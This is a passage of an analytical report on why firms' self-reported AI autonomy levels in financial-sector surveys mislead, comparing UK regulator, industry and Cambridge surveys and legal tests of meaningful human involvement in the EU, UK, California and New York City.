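# Why self-reported autonomy levels in AI deployment surveys mislead

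## What it means to say how autonomous an AI system is

The autonomy of an AI system is the extent to which it acts without a person taking part. Regulators, trade bodies and researchers mostly find out how much autonomy firms give their systems by asking the firms, which usually answer that people remain in control. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) cites a survey that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October 2026, in which only 2% of the firms that answered the detailed questions reported using broadly autonomous agents (AI systems that take actions themselves). The meaning of such a figure depends on what each firm has in mind when it answers, and an ordinary job application illustrates the difficulty.

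The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes an employer using a tool that questions applicants and scores each one red, amber or green in *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of its report *Recruitment rewired*. The hiring manager can see each applicant's score and answers. The manager was trained to review all the scores, but in practice concentrates on the greens, may look at some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them with a click.

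Either the manager or the AI can be said to have rejected the red applicants. No rejection would have happened without the manager's click, and the manager was free to open the answers and put any of those people through. But any other manager with the same habits would have rejected the same people, while a green score would have got each of them a proper reading. Most of the employers that the ICO spoke to called their tools decision support, meaning that the AI advises a person who makes the decision. That describes the procedure as designed. The ICO classed rejections like these as solely automated, which describes how the procedure works when managers are busy. No single label fits the tool, because the same process did give the green applicants a human decision.

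### Capability, permission, process and practice

A single autonomy label can mix up what a system can do, what its owner permits it to do, its role on the process chart, and what happens in each decision.

Capability is the property most easily confused with autonomy, because agents are usually tested on how well they complete tasks alone. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that an agent can have much of one and little of the other. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a program that can only call a calculator has a good deal of autonomy if it runs in the background all day, at high volume and with nobody watching.

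Rules and software settings determine what an AI system is permitted to do. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a framework from inside a large enterprise, uses one five-level scale for what an agent can do and another for how much independence the firm allows it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) divides permission into which actions an agent may take part in and how independently it may carry them out. Under such rules, a purchasing agent could be allowed to prepare payments but still need a person to confirm each one.

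The process chart sets out who should do what, and in which order, but people may not use the system that way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) treats autonomy as a feature of a deployment, which depends on the model's behaviour, how the user supervises it and the product's design. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, requires the user to approve each action by default, but users can switch on automatic approval. Two programmers can therefore use the same model under the same company policy with quite different degrees of autonomy.

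All four can indicate different levels of autonomy for the same system. The recruitment tool had modest abilities, as it scored questionnaires. It had no permission to reject anybody, and the process chart gave every decision to a manager. In practice, though, its score determined what happened to the red applicants.

### In the loop and on the loop

Firms that say people stay in control usually mean one of two arrangements. With a human in the loop, an AI output takes effect only after a person acts, for example by approving it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by default while a person supervises and can interrupt it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. If that person is away, no output takes effect under the first arrangement, while the system keeps acting under the second.

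The difference is easy to miss on a scale. In an influential ranking of automation from 2000, by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, the computer carries out its suggestion at level 5 if the human approves, while at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto before the computer goes ahead. Although these levels are adjacent, Baum and Laux point out that the person's causal role differs in kind between them. If the person doesn't respond, the computer takes no action at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

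The same person can hold several roles in one system. For example, a car might need the driver's confirmation to change lanes, choose its own route unless the driver overrules it, and brake in an emergency too fast for anyone to step in. Whether this car has a human in the loop depends on which decision is meant. The same problem arises with a lender's software that screens applicants, sets interest rates and flags fraud. A survey form with one box for the whole system cannot record a separate answer for each decision.

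*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) ranks having a person in the loop as the strongest form of control and the slowest, but warns that at high volume it degrades into rubber-stamping, which means approving outputs without considering whether they are right. A person who does this all day is still in the loop on Baum and Laux's account, because the process cannot run without their approval. But that person is not overseeing anything. A firm that says "We have a human in the loop" may therefore be describing its process accurately even if nobody is paying attention to the outputs.

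On-the-loop supervision has its own weakness, because the supervisor needs some signal to tell a bad action from one that is merely unusual. In either arrangement, much depends on what the person sees. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong detail in one of its steps, while someone who sees every step may miss the one that matters among hundreds. The finance industry has not settled what "human in the loop" means. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record members from banks and technology firms discussing how to interpret the phrase as systems become more autonomous, and whether one definition could serve different sectors.

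### Ladders of autonomy levels

Many frameworks sort systems into numbered levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for operating undersea equipment remotely. The engineering body SAE later used levels to classify driving automation. For AI agents, Feng and colleagues name each of their five levels after the role that remains for the user. They illustrate the levels by giving the same agent the same request, for a research report, at each one.

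| Level | The user's role | What happens to the request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests searches, summaries and code, and acts only when the user calls on it |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work; the user can take over any part at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for preferences and feedback; the user can pause it and request changes but may have no way to take over |
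| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone and stops only when it fails, needs a password or wants a signature on a consequential action |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything; the user can read its activity log and press an emergency off switch |

Other researchers have adopted this scale. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of agents in use, includes only agents at level 2 or above.

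The same level number means different things on different scales. At level 3 of this scale, the agent leads and the user is a consultant. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scale by Morris and colleagues in which the AI is a consultant at level 2 and collaborates with the user as an equal at level 3. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, A3 means that the agent carries out consequential actions by itself within set limits. A firm that answers "level 3" without naming the scale therefore tells the reader very little.

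The definition has a more serious limit. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user, which suits their purpose of helping developers choose a level. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* also rates commercial products, using public releases and demonstrations as of June 2025, and places OpenAI's Operator at level 2 and the software engineering agent Devin at level 4. But a level based on design describes what happens inside a particular firm only as accurately as the firm's process chart does. The recruitment tool might be recorded at level 1 because, on paper, it supplies information and the manager chooses. For the red applicants, though, the manager was at best an inattentive level 4 approver.

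The same essay lists meaningless rubber-stamping among the unsolved questions at level 4, and it notes that if a level 4 agent needs only a simple approval to do something dangerous, its risk is similar to that of a level 5 agent. The proposed remedy is a test in which the agent starts with no help and a standby user gradually becomes more involved until the agent succeeds at its tasks. This would be a real improvement on relying on marketing material. But it still measures the minimum involvement the agent needs to do the job, and a clerk with four hundred files to clear may actually provide less or more than that.

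### Nominal and effective autonomy

Nominal autonomy is the level of independence a firm declares for an AI system, as distinct from the level the system has in practice. Firms usually base this declaration on how the process is designed to work. For example, a credit model has low nominal autonomy if the lender ticks "decision support" because a clerk signs off every loan.

Effective autonomy is the share of decisions in which an error by the AI would take effect, either because nobody reviews the output or because the reviewer would not correct it. Suppose the lender's clerk receives 100 recommendations, opens the file on 20 of them and accepts the other 80 without opening the file. If the clerk would catch every error among the 20 and none among the 80, effective autonomy is 80%.

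Three rates describe what the reviewer does, and only one of them bears directly on errors:

- The approval rate is the share of AI outputs put to a reviewer that the reviewer accepts. If the clerk accepts 97 of the 100 recommendations, it is 97%.
- The override rate is the share of those outputs that the reviewer changes or rejects. Here it is 3%.
- The catch rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that the reviewer changes or rejects. If 10 of the 100 recommendations were wrong and the clerk changed two of those, it is 20%.

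In this example, the clerk's third override changed a correct recommendation, so it raises the override rate but not the catch rate. An approval rate of 97% is just as ambiguous, because it would be the same if the model had made three mistakes and the clerk had caught every one. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) cautions that a high correction rate is not necessarily a sign of good oversight and that auditors should read it alongside a review of individual cases.

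Effective autonomy is the proportion of decisions in which human review would have let a wrong output stand, which is roughly what most people want to know when they ask whether a person is in control. It covers more than rubber-stamping, because a clerk may study each file carefully and still miss the errors, perhaps because the only account of the applicant is a summary that the AI wrote. A high figure does not show how good the decisions are, since an accurate model that nobody checks may well make fewer mistakes than a conscientious clerk.

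It is harder to observe than the other quantities. When a clerk approves a correct recommendation, the record of that decision doesn't show what the clerk would have done with a wrong one.

### What a survey respondent can see

A compliance or technology manager often fills in the survey for a firm. This person has the policy, the process chart, the supplier's description and perhaps the list of permissions, all of which concern the design. The clerks know whether they open the files, but they don't receive the survey. Software logs might help if someone in the firm has analysed them, but DIGIT reports that only around half of the firms in the 2026 survey said they carried out ongoing monitoring.

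This problem is worse at firms with many uses of AI. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that large UK banks had a median of 39 each, and one respondent is unlikely to have watched people work with all of them. In the same survey, 46% of firms using or planning to use AI said they only partly understood the technology, largely because they had bought it from outside.

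The wording of the questions has the same effect. That survey counted a system as semi-autonomous if it could make a range of decisions on its own but was "designed to involve human oversight for critical or ambiguous decisions". A manager can answer that truthfully from the process chart alone. The employer with the red, amber and green scores could do so too, since it did tell managers in training to review every score.

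Respondents also have reasons to understate or overstate autonomy. A firm may understate it because, as the ICO explains, the rules on solely automated decisions do not apply when a human is meaningfully involved, so the firm avoids the safeguards those rules require. A firm may overstate autonomy because it attracts customers and investors.

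## What surveys of firms ask and report

The October 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) was their fourth on AI in UK finance. It found that 2% of firms use broadly autonomous agents. That figure probably reflects the firms' answers accurately, but it is much weaker evidence of how many decisions AI systems make on their own, mostly because the regulators counted firms rather than decisions.

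### Four levels and one headline

DIGIT reports that 196 firms took part, including banks, insurers and investment firms, but that only 105 completed the full questionnaire with the questions on agents. Of those 105 firms, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. They reported agents at four levels:

| Level | Share of firms | Approximate number of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | 80% | 84 |
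| Executing actions within predefined rules | 46% | 48 |
| Conditional autonomy, where a human must approve certain actions | 22% | 23 |
| Broad autonomy, where agents start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% | 2 |

The firm counts are based on the assumption that each percentage is a share of all 105 firms. The percentages add up to 150%, so firms must have been able to report more than one level, and many evidently did. Since 80% of firms had agents and 80% used agents for decision support, the lowest level, almost every firm with agents reported that level, even if it also reported higher ones.

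Between 46% and 70% of firms (48 to 73 firms) had agents that did more than advise. The share is 46% if every firm with conditional or broad autonomy also had agents acting within rules, and 70% if no firm reported more than one of the three higher levels. The figures of 80% for decision support and 2% for broad autonomy therefore don't show that four firms in five only take advice from their agents.

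It would therefore be equally accurate to say that at least 46% of firms have agents that can take actions. The Chinese financial news outlet 凤凰网财经, in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), relayed a *Financial Times* story on the survey under a headline that paired 80% deployment with 2% high autonomy. The article doesn't mention the 46%, though it does warn that the sample was small and the data was self-reported.

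Agents at that second level may act without anyone approving each action. Suppose a bank's agent refunds account fees of under £50 whenever a customer meets certain conditions. The agent acts within predefined rules, so the bank belongs in the 46%. The bank can truthfully report this level, rather than that of the 2%, even if the agent pays thousands of refunds a day and nobody looks at them. The £50 cap limits the cost of each mistake, but no person checks the agent's judgement of who qualifies, so mistaken refunds still go out.

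The line between the levels is also unclear. An agent that pays refunds overnight has limited real-time human involvement, which is part of the description of broad autonomy. Perhaps it falls short of that level because it only responds to requests and doesn't initiate actions. If it also searches the accounts for customers who are owed money, one respondent might call that initiating an action and another following a rule. Such judgements can change the results because only two of the 105 firms (2%) were at the top level, and one more would have made it 3%.

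### What the 2024 edition counted

In 2024 the Bank of England reported that 2% of *use cases* had fully autonomous decision-making. The 2% in the 2026 edition is a share of *firms*, so the matching figures don't show that nothing changed in two years.

These units can give very different results. About 88 of the 118 firms in the 2024 survey used AI, and the median firm had nine use cases. If each of the 88 had exactly nine, there would have been 792 use cases, and the 2% reported as fully autonomous would be about 16. The same 2% could mean that about 1% of the firms using AI had a fully autonomous system, if all 16 belonged to one large bank, or 18%, if they belonged to 16 different firms.

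The 2024 findings on partial autonomy are even harder to interpret. According to the executive summary, 55% of use cases had some degree of automated decision-making, "with 24% of those being semi-autonomous". Taken literally, this means 24% of the 55%, or about 13% of all use cases, but the intended meaning may be 24% of all use cases, which is nearly twice as many. The figures may also be shares of firms, because the chart of these results is labelled "Percentage of firms with automated decision-making approaches", although its heading refers to use cases. The Bank's text doesn't make clear which reading is correct, so anyone who quotes the 24% has to choose one.

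Fully autonomous systems made up 2% of use cases, and the Bank classed another 2% as automation with dynamic models. Other use cases had some automated decision-making but belonged to none of the named groups. These made up about 38% of all use cases if the semi-autonomous share was 13%, and 27% if it was 24%. The written findings don't describe how involved people were in those decisions.

The two editions also covered different technology. The 2024 question on automated decisions applied to every kind of AI. The most common type, with 32% of use cases, was gradient boosting, a statistical method that combines many small decision trees and is popular for scoring loans and payments. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which most agents run, accounted for 17%. A gradient boosting model that declines suspicious card payments decides without a person, but few people would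 call it an agent. Firms may well have left such systems out of their answers to the 2026 questions on agents, so the 2% could exclude some of the oldest and busiest automation in finance.

There are good reasons, then, not to draw a trend line through the two surveys. DIGIT reports the regulators' warning that changes in respondents and scope limit comparisons even of the basic adoption rate, which rose from 58% of firms in 2022 to 75% in 2024 and 86% in 2026.

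### How 2% and 93% can describe the same industry

In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, published a figure that seems to contradict the regulators' survey. Its press release, *Financial Services Industry Shifts from AI Adoption to Governance* (2026), reported that 62% of financial organisations had deployed agents and that 93% of those had given them some form of autonomy. Banking Dive, a trade news site, reported the second figure as 93% of firms "giving the agents autonomy".

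The findings seem to conflict mostly because the scales start at different points. The full results in the Cloud Security Alliance's *2026 Industry Survey Report* (2026) divide the organisations that use agents into four groups. In 7%, the agents have no autonomy and humans make all the decisions. Another 55% give agents limited autonomy, where the AI performs tasks under active human oversight, which the report calls the classic human in the loop. A further 33% let agents act independently in low-risk situations within set limits, and 5% let them act independently even for critical actions.

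The 93% covers every organisation outside the first group. Most of them said they kept a human in the loop, which other surveys report as evidence that people are in control. So the same system could place a firm in both the Alliance's 93% and the UK survey's decision support figure.

The two surveys also use different denominators, because the Alliance's 93% applies only to organisations with agents. Multiplying its figures by 62% turns them into rough shares of all respondents, which makes a fairer comparison:

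| What respondents reported | Bank of England and FCA, 2026 | Cloud Security Alliance, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents deployed | 80% | 62% |
| Agents that go beyond advice or active supervision | 46% to 70% | 24% |
| Agents at the highest level of the scale | 2% | 3% |

The surveys nearly agree at the highest level, where so few firms are involved that the difference between 2% and 3% means nothing. They disagree most at the middle levels, and one likely reason is the number of levels each firm could report. The Alliance's percentages add up to 100%, so each respondent gave a single level for the whole organisation, whereas UK firms could report every level they used. A bank with twenty supervised assistants and one independent refund agent would probably choose "limited" if it had to choose one level, but would also tick the higher level if it could choose several.

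The surveys are harder to compare because both have a level called conditional autonomy but define it differently. In the UK version, a human must approve certain actions, and 22% of firms reported it. In the Alliance's version, the AI acts alone in low-risk cases within set limits, and about 20% of all respondents chose it. The Alliance's definition is closer to the UK level for acting within predefined rules, where the figure was 46%, so the similar percentages for conditional autonomy don't show that the surveys agree.

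The FCA uses another scale in *The Mills Review*, which describes firms as moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them. According to *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, the review uses a spectrum from the essay *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, on which people move from operators to observers. Observers monitor systems that act continuously within set boundaries. The refund agent fits that description quite well, so a compliance manager could place the same agent near the top of the review's spectrum and at the second of four levels in the FCA's survey.

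Anjuna, which sells software for controlling AI agents, commissioned the Alliance's survey, and the report recommends the kind of technology that Anjuna sells. A finding that nearly every firm has given its agents autonomy is useful to such a company. This commercial interest may help explain why the press release gave the 93% without mentioning the 55% who keep a human in the loop. It is no reason to think that anyone altered the results, and the full report prints the whole scale.

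### Adoption figures from the Cambridge survey

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) has a larger international scope, with answers from 352 financial firms as well as AI vendors and regulators. It found that 52% of the firms were adopting agentic AI, with 29% still piloting it and 23% at the more mature stages, which the researchers call scaling and transforming. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* cites the result as 52% of finance firms "already using agentic AI", although more than half of those firms were still running pilots.

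These stages measure how far a technology has spread through a firm, not how independently it works. One firm may have scaled up an agent that only drafts emails for staff to edit, while another is still piloting an agent that settles insurance claims by itself. The first firm would rank as more advanced in the Cambridge adoption figure, although its agent has far less autonomy.

Firms may be less confident of human control than their answers on autonomy suggest. In the same report, 55% of industry respondents selected loss of human oversight as a risk of AI in finance. They may have been thinking of the future or of other companies, so this does not show that their own firms have lost oversight. The report also notes that AI now produces code so fast, and in such volume, that manual review is becoming less effective.

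### One lender, four surveys

An imaginary lender with three AI systems shows the effect of the different units. An assistant summarises 2,000 loan applications a month for clerks, who make the decisions. An agent issues 30,000 small fee refunds a month under a fixed rule, without human approval. An older fraud model automatically blocks 8,000 card payments a month. People take part in only 2,000 of these 40,000 decisions, so the lender's effective autonomy is at least 95%, even if the clerks read every file carefully.

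In the 2026 UK survey, this lender would report decision support and action within predefined rules. It would not be among the 2% with broad autonomy. It could leave out the fraud model, which isn't an agent in the usual sense. In the 2024 survey, it would have listed three use cases, two of them with automated decision-making. The loan assistant would have counted as much as the refund agent, which makes fifteen times as many decisions.

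The lender's head of security might think of the loan assistant when answering the Cloud Security Alliance survey and choose limited autonomy, or think of the refunds and choose the next level up. Either answer would add to the 93%. In the Cambridge survey, the lender would probably say that it was scaling agentic AI. All of these answers would be true, but nobody could work out the 95% from them.

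Counting use cases instead of firms would help a little, but use cases differ so much in size that the problem would remain. It will also grow as firms add systems, because a single tick on a form will cover more of them. In 2024 the median firm expected to go from nine use cases to 21 within three years, and nearly a quarter expected to have more than 50.

### Who answers the questions

The UK regulators surveyed firms, while the Alliance collected 340 responses from individual professionals, so a large bank could be in its sample several times. Some of the Alliance's respondents worked for cloud providers and regulators. About 22% were staff-level practitioners, who may be closer to daily work than executives and directors but may know less about systems in other departments. When asked whether their organisation used agents at all, 11% of respondents were unsure.

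The Cambridge researchers say their respondents had direct knowledge of their organisation's AI strategy, adoption and governance. They are the right people to ask about budgets and policies, but not about whether clerks read the files.

Respondents know least about the AI that their firms buy from outside. In the 2026 UK survey, outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms classed as highly material (most important). 凤凰网财经 reports that only 24% of firms said they understood these third-party systems in depth, while 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances about security. A supplier can describe what its product does when delivered, but it usually can't see how carefully the customer's staff check the results.

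Respondents may not have thought of AI features built into ordinary business software when they filled in the survey, which would make the reported use of agents too low. The Alliance's report cites the security company Obsidian, which observed 69,749 interactions between users and company data through such features in March 2026. Most of them would have gone unnoticed without a tool that monitors the browser.

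### Which firms take part, and who reads their answers

The choice of firms affects even a simple adoption rate. UK banks supplied 50 of the 118 responses in 2024. That year 95% of insurers used AI, against 57% of firms that run financial infrastructure such as payment systems, so a different mix of sectors would have changed the overall rate of 75%. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* has since used the 75% figure to argue that finance is well ahead of the rest of the economy.

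In the Cambridge survey, fintech companies (young firms built around financial technology) made up 58% of the industry sample, and 57% of them were adopting agentic AI, compared with 45% of traditional institutions. The researchers invited firms through partner organisations and LinkedIn, and acknowledge that firms already interested in AI may have been more willing to answer. The Alliance recruited through its own members, partners and events, and advises treating the results as a guide to direction rather than as precise measurements.

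The surveys also have different dates, and the technology changed quickly over that year. Cambridge collected its answers between October 2025 and January 2026, and the Alliance between January and March 2026. The UK regulators published theirs in October 2026. Some of the rise from 52% to 62% to 80% could be real growth in the use of agents, but there is no way to tell how much because the samples and definitions differ.

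The Bank and the FCA publish only anonymous totals, but firms also know that the regulators who sent the questionnaire will read their answers. A compliance manager choosing between "within predefined rules" and "broad autonomy" therefore has a reason to pick the one that sounds safer, in addition to the legal reasons to describe a system as decision support. If this pressure were strong, the UK survey might show less autonomy than the Alliance's, which supervisors did not run. The UK share at the highest level of autonomy was lower by only one percentage point, which is far too little to prove anything, and the UK share in the middle of the scale was higher.

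The Alliance's own survey provides better evidence that awkward questions affect answers. Nearly a third of its respondents skipped the question on whether their organisation had suffered an AI-related security incident, and the report suggests that rules on reporting incidents may be one of the reasons. A question about autonomy is less alarming than one about security breaches, so the effect there is probably smaller. But a firm can still reduce its reported autonomy without lying or skipping the question, by choosing the lower level when two fit.

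The regulators seem aware that "a human in the loop" won't remain a sufficient answer. Banking Exchange quotes Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, as doubting that firms can realistically rely on a human in the loop for every action an agent takes. If Breeden is right, the firms that now report this kind of control will find it harder to maintain as their agents take on more work. They could keep giving the same answer for some time after it stops being true.

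### What the surveys measure well

Despite these problems, the surveys are a good way to find out whether firms have AI, what they bought it for and what they plan to do next, because a technology manager can check a purchase order or a project plan. The answers are most useful where the question names a task. In the 2026 UK survey, 16% of firms used agents for automated customer communications, or 34% including planned deployments. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to in the coming year, for executing trades, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers.

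The 9% is more informative than the 2% because "broad autonomy" is open to interpretation, while a firm generally knows whether it has given an agent permission to send payments. The 9% also fits a report by 凤凰网财经 that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not allow AI to make trading decisions by itself. It is reasonable to believe that few financial firms have formally handed such decisions to agents. But firms' answers can't establish how much an agent's recommendation determines the decisions that they still assign to people.

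Surveys are also a good source on formal controls, partly because firms sometimes give unflattering answers. DIGIT reports that 94% of the firms that completed the full UK survey had company-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half carried out ongoing monitoring. Similar proportions tested their systems for data leaks or reviewed them periodically. Firms have good reason to tell a regulator that they monitor their AI, so a figure of only about half deserves some trust.

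Even firms that do monitor may not measure the catch rate. In 2024 the Bank and the FCA asked firms to rate the metrics they used to check whether their models were effective. The most common were accuracy and related measures of error, which 88% of firms using AI reported, followed by operational efficiency at 74% and the robustness and stability of the model at 72%. None of these metrics shows how many of a model's mistakes a lender's clerks approve.

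## How legal definitions shape what firms declare

Surveys offer firms several levels of autonomy, but laws on automated decisions mostly distinguish only between decisions that count as automated, which bring duties such as notices, audits and appeals, and those that don't. Firms usually judge for themselves which category their systems fall into, often before any survey arrives. A compliance manager with a legal memo stating that people make the decisions will probably give the same answer in a survey.

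That memo can save the firm a lot of work. National Law Review, a legal news site, tells businesses that with enough human involvement they can use decision technology in California and "avoid the burdensome compliance activities" in the state's rules. The advice is proper, and a firm might follow it by training good reviewers. But a firm that says a human makes the decisions is also claiming an exemption.

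### When a score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them about as seriously. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union treated this as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. A firm can make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. It must also explain the logic involved. Where it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person have a human intervene, give their view and contest the result.

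Read literally, "solely" would put a decision outside the article if a human contributed even a single click. The SCHUFA case tested a similar way around the article. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked the company about her data, it gave her the score and a rough outline of the method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions, which in the surveys' terms would make its product decision support.

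The Court disagreed. It held that "decision" is broad enough to include the calculation of a score, and SCHUFA's calculation was plainly automated. The remaining issue was the score's effect on the applicant, which depended on what the banks did with it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led a bank to refuse the loan. Because the score played "a determining role" in granting credit, producing it was itself an automated decision.

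The Court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to OQ. The bank might have to explain it but would be unable to, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The judgment matters for self-reported autonomy because the Court based its answer on what banks did with low scores, not on anyone's process chart. It is less helpful for deciding other cases. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that the Court relied on the German court's description of how strongly lenders draw on the scores. The Court set no threshold, so a supplier whose customers follow its low scores 80% of the time can't be sure whether the judgment applies to it. A high rate of agreement, like a high approval rate, also doesn't prove that the bankers stopped thinking for themselves.

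The reasoning also concerned three parties, so it applies most directly to scores that a firm buys from outside. The supplier's legal status then depends on how its customers use the scores, which it usually can't see. An employer that builds its own tool still faces the older question of whether its managers really take part in the decisions. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22, but its draft kept the reference to decisions based solely on automated processing.

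### Meaningful involvement in the UK

Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, replaced the UK's version of Article 22. Under the new Article 22A, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. A click alone is therefore not meaningful involvement, which fits the ICO's view that the hiring manager's red rejections were solely automated.

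The Act also loosened the rules, keeping tight restrictions mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. A firm can fully automate most other significant decisions if it tells the people affected and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A German lender that fully automates such a decision must fit one of three exceptions to a prohibition, so a UK lender has less to gain from claiming human involvement. If legal burden were all that mattered, UK firms should have become more willing to call their decisions automated since February 2026.

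*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by London's local government technology office (LOTI) with the law firm Shoosmiths, explains that human review has two functions under these rules. It helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and firms must also provide it to comply with data protection law. A firm could therefore answer "human review available" in a survey whether its staff check every decision in advance or look only when somebody complains.

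The same section of the Act contains a much looser test for the intelligence services. Their processing counts as entirely automated only if it lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". The hiring manager who rejects red applicants unread has that opportunity every time. A process chart can therefore satisfy this test, though not the stricter one. Ministers can also make regulations on whether particular arrangements count as meaningful involvement, so a firm's correct answer could change while its staff and software stay the same.

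### California's three requirements

California's privacy agency, the CPPA, has finished its rules on automated decision-making technology, and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, gives 1 January 2027 as the date they take effect. (A Colorado law with a very different threshold starts on the same day.) The Californian rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits* quotes the definition of involvement, under which the reviewer must:

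- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

This is far more specific than "meaningful". The hiring manager had training and authority but didn't analyse anything about the red applicants, so those rejections would fail the test. A manager who read the answers would pass even if they never noticed a wrong score.

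An earlier draft of the CPPA's definition, described in Kegler Brown's *Clarifying CCPA Requirements for the Use of Automated Decisionmaking Technology*, also covered technology that substantially facilitates human decisions. The agency narrowed the definition after Governor Gavin Newsom urged caution, according to Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*. A scoring tool whose output a manager relied on heavily, but with proper review, could have counted as automated decision-making under the draft but does not under the final text. One commenter feared that companies would call their algorithms AI to escape the rules. The agency replied that the rules apply to any technology that replaces human decisions, including AI.

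California has set a stricter standard for firing people. Dent (2026), in *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers*, reported the law's enactment in October 2026. From July 2027, a human reviewer must use information from outside the system to independently verify an automated decision to discipline or dismiss someone (Employment Practices Solutions, *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)*, 2026). The outside information gives the reviewer a fair chance of finding mistakes that the AI's own summary would hide.

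### Local Law 144 and the weight of a score

New York City's law is the best case for studying self-classification because both researchers and auditors have examined the results. *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers tools that issue a score, classification or recommendation and are "used to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring or promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary and notify applicants who live in the city. Penalties reach $1,500 per violation, and each day of noncompliant use counts as a separate violation.

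Before enforcement began in July 2023, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection defined "substantially assist" more narrowly than the phrase suggests. A tool meets the definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people.

Employers can easily satisfy or avoid the test of weight by changing how they describe their scoring. Suppose an employer ranks applicants by a total that is 40% AI score, 30% CV and 30% interview. The AI score has the largest weight, so the law applies. If the employer merges the CV and interview into a "manager's assessment" worth 60%, it could argue that the law no longer applies, even though every applicant's total stays the same.

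Stated weights can also be a poor guide to influence. If AI scores carry 40% of the weight and run from 0 to 100, they can move an applicant's total by 40 points. If managers' ratings carry the other 60% but almost all fall between 70 and 80, ratings in that range can move it by only 6. They can't change the order of two applicants whose AI scores differ by more than 15 points, so the AI determines most of the ranking despite its smaller weight.

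*Null Compliance* (2024), a study by researchers at Cornell University and the Data & Society Research Institute, examined how employers used this freedom. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites and job pages of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers chose the employers at random from a list of 511, built largely from firms that had hired Cornell graduates. They checked the students' findings and then invited the employers to correct any errors.

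Only 18 of the 391 employers had posted a bias audit, and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. Among the 267 that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had an audit and 12 a notice. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, or may have judged that their tools fell outside the definition. Others may have hidden the page, or sent notices by email, which the students would have missed because they didn't submit applications. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can count the employers that comply but can't tell whether the rest are violating the law.

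Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. That is a small, self-selected group, and some of the 23 may have had no automated tool. Still, employers' websites showed odd uses of the law's definition. One employer published a bias audit with a long disclaimer saying the law didn't cover its tool. Others said they did not rely solely on automated tools, but that alone doesn't exempt them, because the law also covers tools whose output carries the most weight in a decision.

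An employer can have good reason to commission an audit and then keep it private. Local Law 144 sets no limit on bias, but published figures could help someone sue under other discrimination laws. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) searched for all public audits and had found only 44 reports by early November 2024. Of the 386 measurements in the published audits, only nine fell below the 0.8 ratio that US employment lawyers use as a rough warning sign. In a companion study, auditors said that some clients had paid for audits of tools the law covers and declined to post them.

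### What the state's auditors could and couldn't find

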